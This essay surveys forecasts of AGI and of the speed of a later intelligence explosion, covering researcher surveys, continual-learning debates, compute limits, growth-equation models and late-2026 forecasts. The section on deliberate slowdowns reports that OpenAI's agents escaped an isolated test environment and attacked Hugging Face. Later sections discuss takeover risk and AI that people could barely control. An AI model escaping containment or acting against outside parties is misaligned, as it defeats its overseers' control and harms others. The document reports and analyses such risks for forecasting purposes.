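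The AI Impacts date of 2042 comes from answers that were almost two years old by the time of METR's November findings. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. It moved five years earlier between the last two surveys, which were little more than a year apart, so a survey today would probably give an even earlier date.

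As in 2023, the median date for automating every occupation was decades later, at 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference, so both dates are fairly weak evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported, however, that the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

Samotsvety's forecasters made their predictions before GPT-4 was released. They defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and its human rivals are in the top 5% for knowledge and can consult experts. The eight forecasters' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041 and a median of 2038. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030. They thought this would be roughly a fifth more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, which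 makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Samotsvety warns that its good record comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that its members are unusually interested in AI for superforecasters, which might favour early dates. The more recent Metaculus forecast gives a 25% chance by 2029, with a median of 2033. If that median refers to the site's harder question, it barely moved during a year of progress, since it was July 2032 in early 2025.

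All four forecasts predate METR's November findings, and Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, still cited the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 in a comparison on 12 November. A smaller survey of researchers is more recent. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. These dates are much earlier than those of AI Impacts, perhaps because the standard is lower or because opinion changed in the intervening 22 months, but a sample of 103 is too small to show which.

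Forecasters' recent record also gives some reason to discount the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI progress over the previous 18 months was faster than both superforecasters and AI researchers had expected.

Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He says AGI could take longer because progress may be harder near the top of the human range, where AI has less data to learn from. He also worries that AI may be unable to learn on the job, and that computing power may run short from about 2028.

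### The missing ability to learn

The best-known argument for a late date is that current AI models don't learn as people do, continually and from little experience, and that making them bigger won't change that. On this view, AGI needs at least one new idea, and nobody knows when someone will have it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that much of human workers' value comes from their ability to learn on the job. A new employee is often of little use in the first week but hard to replace after a year, because by then they know the customers, their colleagues and their own common mistakes. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

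Training a language model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Anything the model learns during a task lasts only while the relevant text stays in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Developers could keep adjusting the weights while the model works, but teaching it something new this way tends to damage its older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

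Models also need far more text than people do. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words while learning to speak, and a leading model trains on trillions. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as the largest language models have from text. On that view, people also learn from large amounts of data, and AI should learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data.

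Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that the problem lies in neural networks themselves, because they do well on cases close to their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. He wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, has named continual learning as one of several missing pieces, and *situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his estimate for AGI as about a decade away. Because the critics disagree about what is missing, it is hard to say when someone will supply it, and at least some of them are probably wrong about the obstacle.

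Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a more detailed version of the argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 with Abram Demski, another researcher concerned with AI risk. Demski at the time put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen focuses on where ideas come from. He argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas a language model gets the concept from people who already had it. He thinks the ability that matters for AGI is forming ideas independently, even ideas that someone else has already had.

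Demski agreed with much of this. He thought that models were poor at creative work and that a person with the same knowledge could do much more with it. He described long and apparently accurate conversations with a language model about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but said it made basic mistakes when he asked something unlike a textbook question.

They disagreed about whether developers could fix this with roughly their current approach. Demski pointed out that developers had already twice raised the limit on what models can learn. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. In 2022, OpenAI introduced a chatbot that it had also trained on human ratings. This raised the limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could produce. In 2024 the company began releasing reasoning models, and on problems whose answers a computer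 can check, the limit no longer depends on human judgement. Demski expected more changes of this size.

He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters while growing up. Some of these models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. So a model can learn basic language from far less text than the big companies use. But GPT-2 was very weak by current standards, and Benson-Tilsen didn't see why the result should reassure anyone.

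His own explanation for the gap is that text records the results of thinking but leaves out most of the process. A published proof doesn't include the failed attempts, or the many small judgements that led the mathematician to abandon them, so a model can't copy them. Reinforcement learning partly solves this, because the model makes failed attempts of its own. But it requires a way to check the result, and it's hard to see how a computer could check whether a new concept is a good one.

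Benson-Tilsen also thinks people overlook part of what impressive AI results show. When a model does something that seemed to need general intelligence, this is evidence both that the model is more intelligent and that the task needed less intelligence than everyone had assumed. Chess is an older example. When a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do much else.

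If AGI does need new ideas, the history of science gives little help in predicting when they will come. Benson-Tilsen says that most researchers never have an idea of the necessary depth, and that a good researcher has perhaps one. He put the chance that the leading companies' current research would produce AGI by 2030 at below 4%. A sceptic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* is far more certain, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The argument from missing ideas can't support such a low number, because someone who doesn't know when the ideas will come can't be nearly certain that they won't come in the next nine years. Benson-Tilsen concludes that, because the timing is unknown, a forecast should be spread over a long period.

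### Could AI reach AGI without a breakthrough?

One reply is that models can learn well enough without changing their weights. Many can now read hundreds of thousands of words at once, so an AI could read a project's whole history before starting work. It could also keep notes on its mistakes and consult them later. Notes should work well for facts, such as which customer hates phone calls, but may work less well for skills, just as reading detailed notes on someone's driving lessons doesn't make you a good driver. Alexander leaves open whether notes will be enough.

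A company could also retrain its model every month on the previous version's work. That would be slower than human learning, but every copy of the model would benefit from what one copy had learned. Retraining would still run into catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, and most office work doesn't produce results that a computer can check.

Another reply is that critics have named missing abilities before, and the abilities then arrived. One example comes from the debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen. Demski complained in 2025 that when he asked models to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a basic error, which newer versions only made harder to spot. In February 2026, OpenAI said that its model's proofs for about five of the ten First Proof research problems were probably correct. This is strong evidence against the claim that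 models can only repeat textbook mathematics, but much weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, because people had already decided that the problems were worth proving. METR's staff got nothing useful when they asked models to design new AI evaluations, which fits his view better.

At the debate's live session, an audience member asked whether Demski was playing whack-a-mole, since he could suggest a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen raised but there would always be others nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI developers can work this way because they can keep trying after they fail. He also thought AI could help before it had overcome every weakness. If it automated the laborious parts of research, human researchers would have more time for creative thinking and would find the missing ideas sooner.

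This last reply is probably the most important for forecasts of AGI by 2028, and METR's November findings seem to support it. Benson-Tilsen had accepted that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two. METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. However, METR measured progress on a capabilities index built from benchmarks, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the companies aren't working on the ideas that matter, so that even tripling their speed wouldn't help. A higher score on the index can't settle this, because he and Demski disagree about whether that kind of progress leads to AGI at all.

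Even if the doubling applies to the missing ideas, it may not be enough to produce AGI within two years. Suppose human researchers alone would need another 20 years to find them. They would need 10 years if they worked twice as fast, and would have to work ten times as fast to finish in two. AGI by the end of 2028 therefore requires that the ideas are already close, that AI's contribution keeps growing quickly, or that current methods can reach AGI without new ideas.

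Many researchers seem to think the ideas needed for AGI are close. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews survey, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were sufficient. Yet 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must hold both views.

AGI forecasts have changed often. Demski admitted that his median date for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. The release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 moved him towards earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes the same shift across the field in early 2025, followed by a reversal later that year that left forecasts even longer than they had been before reasoning models. FutureSearch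 found that Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. Forecasts that change direction twice in about eighteen months probably depend too much on the latest few models, and this applies equally to the late dates of 2025 and the early ones of 2026.

### Chips, power and money

Even if no ability is missing, progress could slow if yearly growth in computing power becomes too expensive. Suppose a company's largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. It would cost $81 billion after four years and $729 billion after six, which no company could easily pay.

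Equipment could run short before the money does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only three manufacturers make in large quantities, and a new memory factory takes years to build. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the grid operator may need several years to connect it. Some developers install their own gas turbines instead, but large turbines have long waiting lists too.

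Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of additional compute. On his reading of results that OpenAI published, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think for three times as long on each problem. Matching the benefit of thinking 100 times as long would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could manage once reinforcement learning already used a large share of its compute.

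Investors' expectations could make a slowdown worse. Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect much better AI. If a new generation of models disappointed them, they might spend less, and the next generation would improve less too. Demski expects that AI companies would then have to live on the income from their current products. The companies' revenue has grown quickly, though, so they depend less on investors' optimism than they did a few years ago.

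People with short timelines often accept these limits. Demski thought that the growth in computing clusters might struggle to continue after 2028, and couldn't continue after 2030 without something extreme happening. Todd predicted in March 2025 that the main ways of improving AI would all keep working through 2028, and he says they have so far. The limits therefore start to matter at about the time these forecasters expect AGI, and they matter more if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

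Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.88^4, or 40%. If the 12% rate continues, the total chance passes 50% in 2032 and 90% in about 2045. If compute growth instead stalls after 2030 and the yearly chance drops to 3%, the total reaches 50% in 2036 and 90% in about 2090, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is still 40%.

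Limits on compute are therefore a weak objection to AGI by 2028 unless they take effect almost immediately. Ord's date of 2027 would be early enough, as would a severe shortage of memory chips in the next year.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies might also choose to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it had stronger safeguards.

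On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this didn't go far enough. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and that each could simply stop. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

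The summer's pauses don't seem to have delayed Anthropic much, since it still trained its three unreleased models between July and October. A long pause at one company would also have a limited effect on the date of AGI if its competitors continued.

A long, deliberate slowdown across the industry would leave the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues untested rather than disproved, because they made it on the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

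This condition could be used to excuse any failed prediction, so the length of the slowdown matters. A two-week pause might explain why an AI system arrived a month late, but it couldn't explain a delay of two years. Forecasters can make their predictions easier to test by saying in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown and what they expect to see before one begins. If AI's contribution to research stopped growing in early 2027 while the companies were still training at full speed, that would be evidence against the forecast, even if they all paused later that year.

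Different assumptions about deliberate delay also explain some of the apparent disagreement between short and long timelines. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2028 without a slowdown and in 2035 with one, and think a slowdown has a 60% chance. Their overall median would then be 2035. Someone who gives 2028 assuming no slowdown might agree with them completely about the technology.

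## The view that superintelligence follows quickly

People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI start from Good's argument that AI able to do AI research would produce better AI, which would then speed up the research. If this feedback is strong enough, the step from AGI to superintelligence could take months, even after decades of work to reach AGI.

### Five premises

Good made the argument in a few sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers developed it in more detail in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). Chalmers argued that people who can build human-level AI will probably be able to extend the same method to build something better than human, which could then build something better still. For this to continue, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the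 last, the growth has no limit, but if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), AI never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

In Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence*, human researchers at first do most of the work of improving the AI. After a point he called the crossover, the AI contributes more than they do, and from then on the effort grows as the AI improves. If further gains don't get harder to find, the AI improves exponentially.

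Between them, these arguments need five premises:

- AGI can do AI research.
- A company can run many copies of it at high speed.
- Better AI adds to the research effort.
- The returns to that effort don't fall too quickly.
- The ceiling on AI ability lies far above human ability.

An AGI that matches people at "nearly all" cognitive work might still lack something that research depends on. If people had to keep doing a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the AI did the rest. For superintelligence to follow quickly, the AI therefore has to choose experiments and interpret results as well as write code, and the company has to let it continue without waiting for people. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation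 Forethought, and assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, make sure it is safe or assess the legal risk.

Running many copies of an AGI takes a lot of chips, but a company that has just trained one already owns them. In a rough example from Davidson and Houlden, the company's chips perform 10^21 operations per second and the AI needs 10^15, their estimate for a human brain. The company could then run the equivalent of a million people. If it employs 1,000 researchers, it could replace each one with about 30 AI systems that each think about 30 times as fast as a person.

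Software improvements can add to the research effort by making each copy of the AI cheaper to run, faster or more capable. But the feedback would be weaker if the company used those gains to serve more paying customers instead of to do more research.

Returns to research fall when researchers find the easy improvements first. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and its supply of chips was still growing at the time.

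How far AI can surpass humans depends on the task. Chess programs are now far better than any human, but no program can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because an attentive child can already play it perfectly. The argument that superintelligence would follow quickly holds only if AI research, and the other skills that would make a superintelligence powerful, are more like chess.

If the premises about research ability and copying are true but the others are not, AI progress speeds up once, when AI takes over the research. The returns to further research determine whether progress keeps accelerating, and the ceiling on AI capability determines how far it can go.

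### A model of the feedback

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let L be the research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice the effort would give twice the pace. It is normally lower, because people working at the same time get in each other's way and because experiments need chips as well as researchers. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the pace by about 29%.

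When people do the research, L depends on hiring. When AI does it, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. The usual way to express this is as a ratio, r = λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

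Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. At a constant rate, software would double four times in the first year and become 16 times as good. If r is 1.5, λ is 0.75 and each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, so the second takes 2.5 months and the third 2.1. Software would then double about 5.8 times in the year and become about 57 times as good. If r is 0.7, λ is 0.35 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, so software would double about 3.5 times and become about 11 times as good.

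The gap between these cases is modest in the first year and enormous later. With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must fail before then. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress continues. With r at 0.7, software still doubles another two and a half times in the second year.

Davidson and Houlden remove the infinity by lowering r a little with every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software is as good as it can get.

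### Estimating r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence about r. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the period when people did all the work. Eth and Davidson concluded that returns may well be high enough for progress to accelerate after AI takes over the research.

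Davidson and Houlden start from the best data they know of, Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision. Each time the research effort doubled, the efficiency of training vision models doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjust this figure five times to fit the situation in which AI does the research:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
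| Gains after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the adjustment for gains after training, the calculation would give about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Without the adjustment for hardware, it would give about 2.1, and progress would accelerate sharply. Some steps also rest on thin evidence. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

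Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1 when AI takes over. The data show little more than that r could easily be on either side of 1.

Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is comparable to r, his estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, below the lowest value Davidson and Houlden consider.

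### How much progress in a year

How fast AI improves also depends on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as the point at which AI does as much work as if each researcher were replaced by 30 systems that are equally able and think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to speed up by much less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and the company has no more chips than before. They estimate that progress would be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

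Davidson and Houlden draw this range from several estimates. Five AI researchers directly estimated the effect on overall progress, and their average answer was a factor of 5. That implies a factor of about 10 for software alone, since software has produced roughly half of recent progress. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28 for software. The growth equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

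They ran the simulation many times with different values for the first jump, for r and for the distance to the ceiling. In every run they held the company's computing power constant, so all the progress had to come from software. Matching three years of overall progress at the recent rate therefore takes six years' worth of software progress.

The last column of the table below gives their results. The column before it gives the chance that the first jump alone is large enough, which follows from the range of 2 to 32 without any feedback.

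| Progress at the recent overall rate | Time taken | Software speed-up needed | Chance that the first jump is enough | Chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the feedback barely changes the odds. Runs in which progress accelerates seem to cancel out those in which it slows or nears the ceiling. The best-known result, a roughly 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, therefore depends mostly on the assumed size of the first jump, and much of the evidence for that size is the opinion of a few researchers. Over four months, however, the feedback roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress, and ten years' progress would be impossible without it.

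At the median settings, there is hardly an explosion. Software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over. It then accelerates, peaks less than 50% above that level, and starts to slow about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, when r falls below 1. Progress at this pace would still be extremely fast by normal standards, and could be just as hard for people to manage as a pace that kept rising.

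Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first version of ChatGPT. The simulation starts with AI that can already do the work of an AI company's researchers, so another step of that size would probably produce systems well above human level in many fields. But it might not be enough for superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at AI research is about six years of progress beyond full automation, and one that far exceeds the best humans in every field may be about ten.

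On that conversion, the chance that superintelligence in every field follows within a year of automated AI research is about 20%, not 60%. New chips would add only a little to this. Computing power has produced about half of recent progress, so if it kept growing at the old rate, it would add about half a year's worth of progress in that year. The central forecast in *AI 2027*, which Davidson and Houlden translate as ten years of progress in 13 months, is also close to the pace they give a 20% chance.

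Their results still imply faster progress than most people expect. They use estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to describe how six years of progress would change a company that starts with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would end with 30 million systems, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass a top human expert by almost three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

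They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a completely new kind of AI. This makes them more cautious than Bostrom, who thought the transition from human level to superintelligence might take days or weeks.

### Retraining and the ceiling

The company could develop a new generation of AI every few weeks, even though training a model often takes months, if it used some of its software gains to shorten training instead of making the model better. Suppose the pace of progress would otherwise double after every five doublings of software. If training time has to halve whenever the pace doubles, one more doubling of software goes into faster training, so the pace doubles after every six. When Davidson and Houlden added this rule to their simulation, none of the results in the table moved by more than two percentage points. The rule also makes progress slow down more gradually,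 because training can take longer again as the pace falls.

In another version, AI takes over gradually, starting with a 10% boost to software progress and building up over five years as the company adds computing power. The general conclusion stays the same.

The ceiling is harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden start from human learning. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, becoming an expert takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first AI to automate research will take about 10^28 operations. On these figures, people learn 10,000 times as efficiently as that AI, so there is room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI matches them.

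Human learning is probably also far from the limit of efficiency. We spend only a small part of our lives studying anything relevant to our jobs, and most of what we read could be better written. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps one new piece of data per second, which is far less data than the usual rule for training language models would recommend for a network of that size. The brain also has to fit inside a skull and is built from slow cells. Davidson and Houlden assign a factor to each limit and multiply the factors, then lower the top of the range because some gains may overlap. They conclude that human learning is another 10,000 to 10 billion times less efficient than the best possible method.

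Software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over the research, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Even the lower figure would be far larger than any gain on record. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. They describe the estimate as partly guesswork and a massive remaining uncertainty. There is a good case that the ceiling is somewhere above human learning, but almost no direct evidence that it is 10 billion times higher.

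### Davidson's forecast for 2027

Davidson had built a broader model in 2023, which included spending on chips and the effects of partly automated work. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the model's main forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Davidson objected to people calling this a "slow takeoff", since progress can be continuous and still very fast.

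In November 2026, the AI Futures Project used a simpler model of his, which Lifland and colleagues call a toy model. The model forecasts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", meaning that r in the growth equation stays above 1 for long enough.

The growth equation shows how such an early date can come from recent data. For any constant r above 1, the pace of progress doubles whenever the time left before the curve becomes vertical halves. So if the pace doubled over the past year, two years were left a year ago and one year is left now.

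The calculation is very sensitive to the size of the acceleration, for which METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace became 1.3 times as fast over the past year, 40 months remain, compared with six months if it became three times as fast. The AI Futures Project attributes a factor of 1.7 to AI, which gives 17 months. Mowshowitz warns that in forecasts of this kind generally, a small change in the rate of acceleration can dramatically change the forecast date.

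The shape of the curve is also a problem. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the scores of Anthropic's models as rising in a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. In an intelligence explosion, the line should keep getting steeper. A single change of slope could be the start of one, but it could also be a one-time gain from the first really useful coding agents, which would be little guide to 2027. A year of noisy test scores isn't enough to tell these apart. The equation also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to AI's ability, which isn't true yet because people still set the direction of the research.

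Davidson's forecast is also conditional, so someone who gives a software-only singularity a 60% chance should think the chance of superintelligence within about a year is well below 60%.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming forecasts of November 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, and he headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

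In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues without slowing down. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. The forecast is about timelines as well as takeoff speed, because AI would have to take over most AI research early enough in the year to leave time for the remaining steps. If the chance of that were 60%, for example, superintelligence would have to follow within the year in more than half of those cases to give one in three overall.

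He changed his mind about how quickly this could happen partly because of how well AI was doing at research tasks in mathematics and computer science. He was also swayed by METR's report on Anthropic, which he took to be consistent with a rough doubling in the pace of progress over the previous six to twelve months. He thought it important that this doubling already included the effects of any diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

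He set out the wider case in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto. BetaKit (2026) reports that he saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, and thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for another ten years before slowing. If AI improved as much in the next four years as it had since 2018, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. That forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Christiano thinks AI doing its own research could bring the same result much sooner.

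He doesn't derive the one-in-three figure from a published model. In the lectures, as published by Christiano and Wiblin, he said of his estimates for an AI takeover that any number is someone's subjective opinion. The same is presumably true of his estimate for superintelligence. It carries weight because he has thought about the question for a long time, and because he says his biggest past mistake was expecting slower progress than occurred.

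Patel's own forecast is less extreme, but it has also changed a lot. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by 2032. In The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he now expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### Could AI research go the way of mathematics?

Christiano's most concrete argument is an analogy with mathematics. Models went from the faulty proofs that Demski complained about in 2025 to OpenAI's First Proof results in February 2026. In May, another OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, a result Shapira (2026) discusses in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, out of a given number on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a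 grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found a better one.

The results then came faster. Rodriguez mentions a problem that AI helped to settle after 87 years. BetaKit reports a massive surge of AI-driven advances in October, which Christiano thought surpassed those of the previous decade. AI had gone from being weak at mathematics to working at research level in little over a year, and he asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

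Mathematics and machine learning are both technical fields in which people do most of their work on a computer. AI companies have a stronger reason to automate machine learning, since it is their own business, and they are investing heavily in doing so. A surge in machine learning would also help produce further advances, because a better training method can improve the model that looks for the next one. The surge in mathematics didn't have this effect, since proving a theorem about points on a surface doesn't make the next model much better at proving theorems.

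Christiano acknowledges that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can check a proof without running an experiment, but a company usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Methods that work in small models also sometimes fail in large ones. Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 large experiments a month. If AI raises the number of promising ideas from 100 to 10,000, the company can still test only 20 a month at full scale. The extra ideas help only if the AI can pick out the best ones by reasoning or with small experiments.

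How much this slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power, which people disagree about. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, though none of them had worked under those conditions. If they are right, small experiments and careful thought can make up for much of the lost computing power.

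AI probably improved so quickly in mathematics in large part because success there is easy to check during training. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, calls mathematics the field in which AI has progressed fastest. Predictions for other fields that are based on mathematics are therefore likely to be too early. Patel and Sanderson also discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a new mathematical concept was valuable, so even in mathematics the quick results may come mainly from problems that people had already stated clearly. Some machine learning tasks are also clearly stated and easy to check, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, but deciding which line of research to pursue for the next year is not.

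A surge of results also doesn't show how quickly returns fall. Mathematicians had left a large stock of open problems, and AI could solve some of them by connecting published ideas that no single person knew all of. The pace may drop once it has solved the easier ones. Machine learning probably has a similar stock of neglected ideas, which could produce an impressive year without starting a self-reinforcing process. In terms of the five premises, the mathematics results are good evidence that AI can learn to do research in a technical field surprisingly quickly, but almost no evidence about r.

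According to OpenAI's records of its own research, in October 2026, the month of the surge in mathematics, its agents still failed on most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, though their success rate had nearly tripled since March. AI research was therefore well behind mathematics but improving quickly, as one would expect from Christiano's analogy if the same change were about to happen in AI research. If that change is coming, the success rate on these tasks should rise steeply during 2027, and the tasks that still need a person should get much longer.

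## The view that the step to superintelligence is slow or uncertain

Many people who expect AI to take over AI research still doubt that superintelligence would follow within months. They accept that better AI would speed up the work, but think research would run short of something AI can't quickly supply, or that each advance would take more effort than the last. Others think AI could become superhuman at research long before it became powerful in the world.

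*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) describes four sources of friction that might prevent such an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson. They think AI could overcome all this friction, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

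### Too few chips to test the ideas

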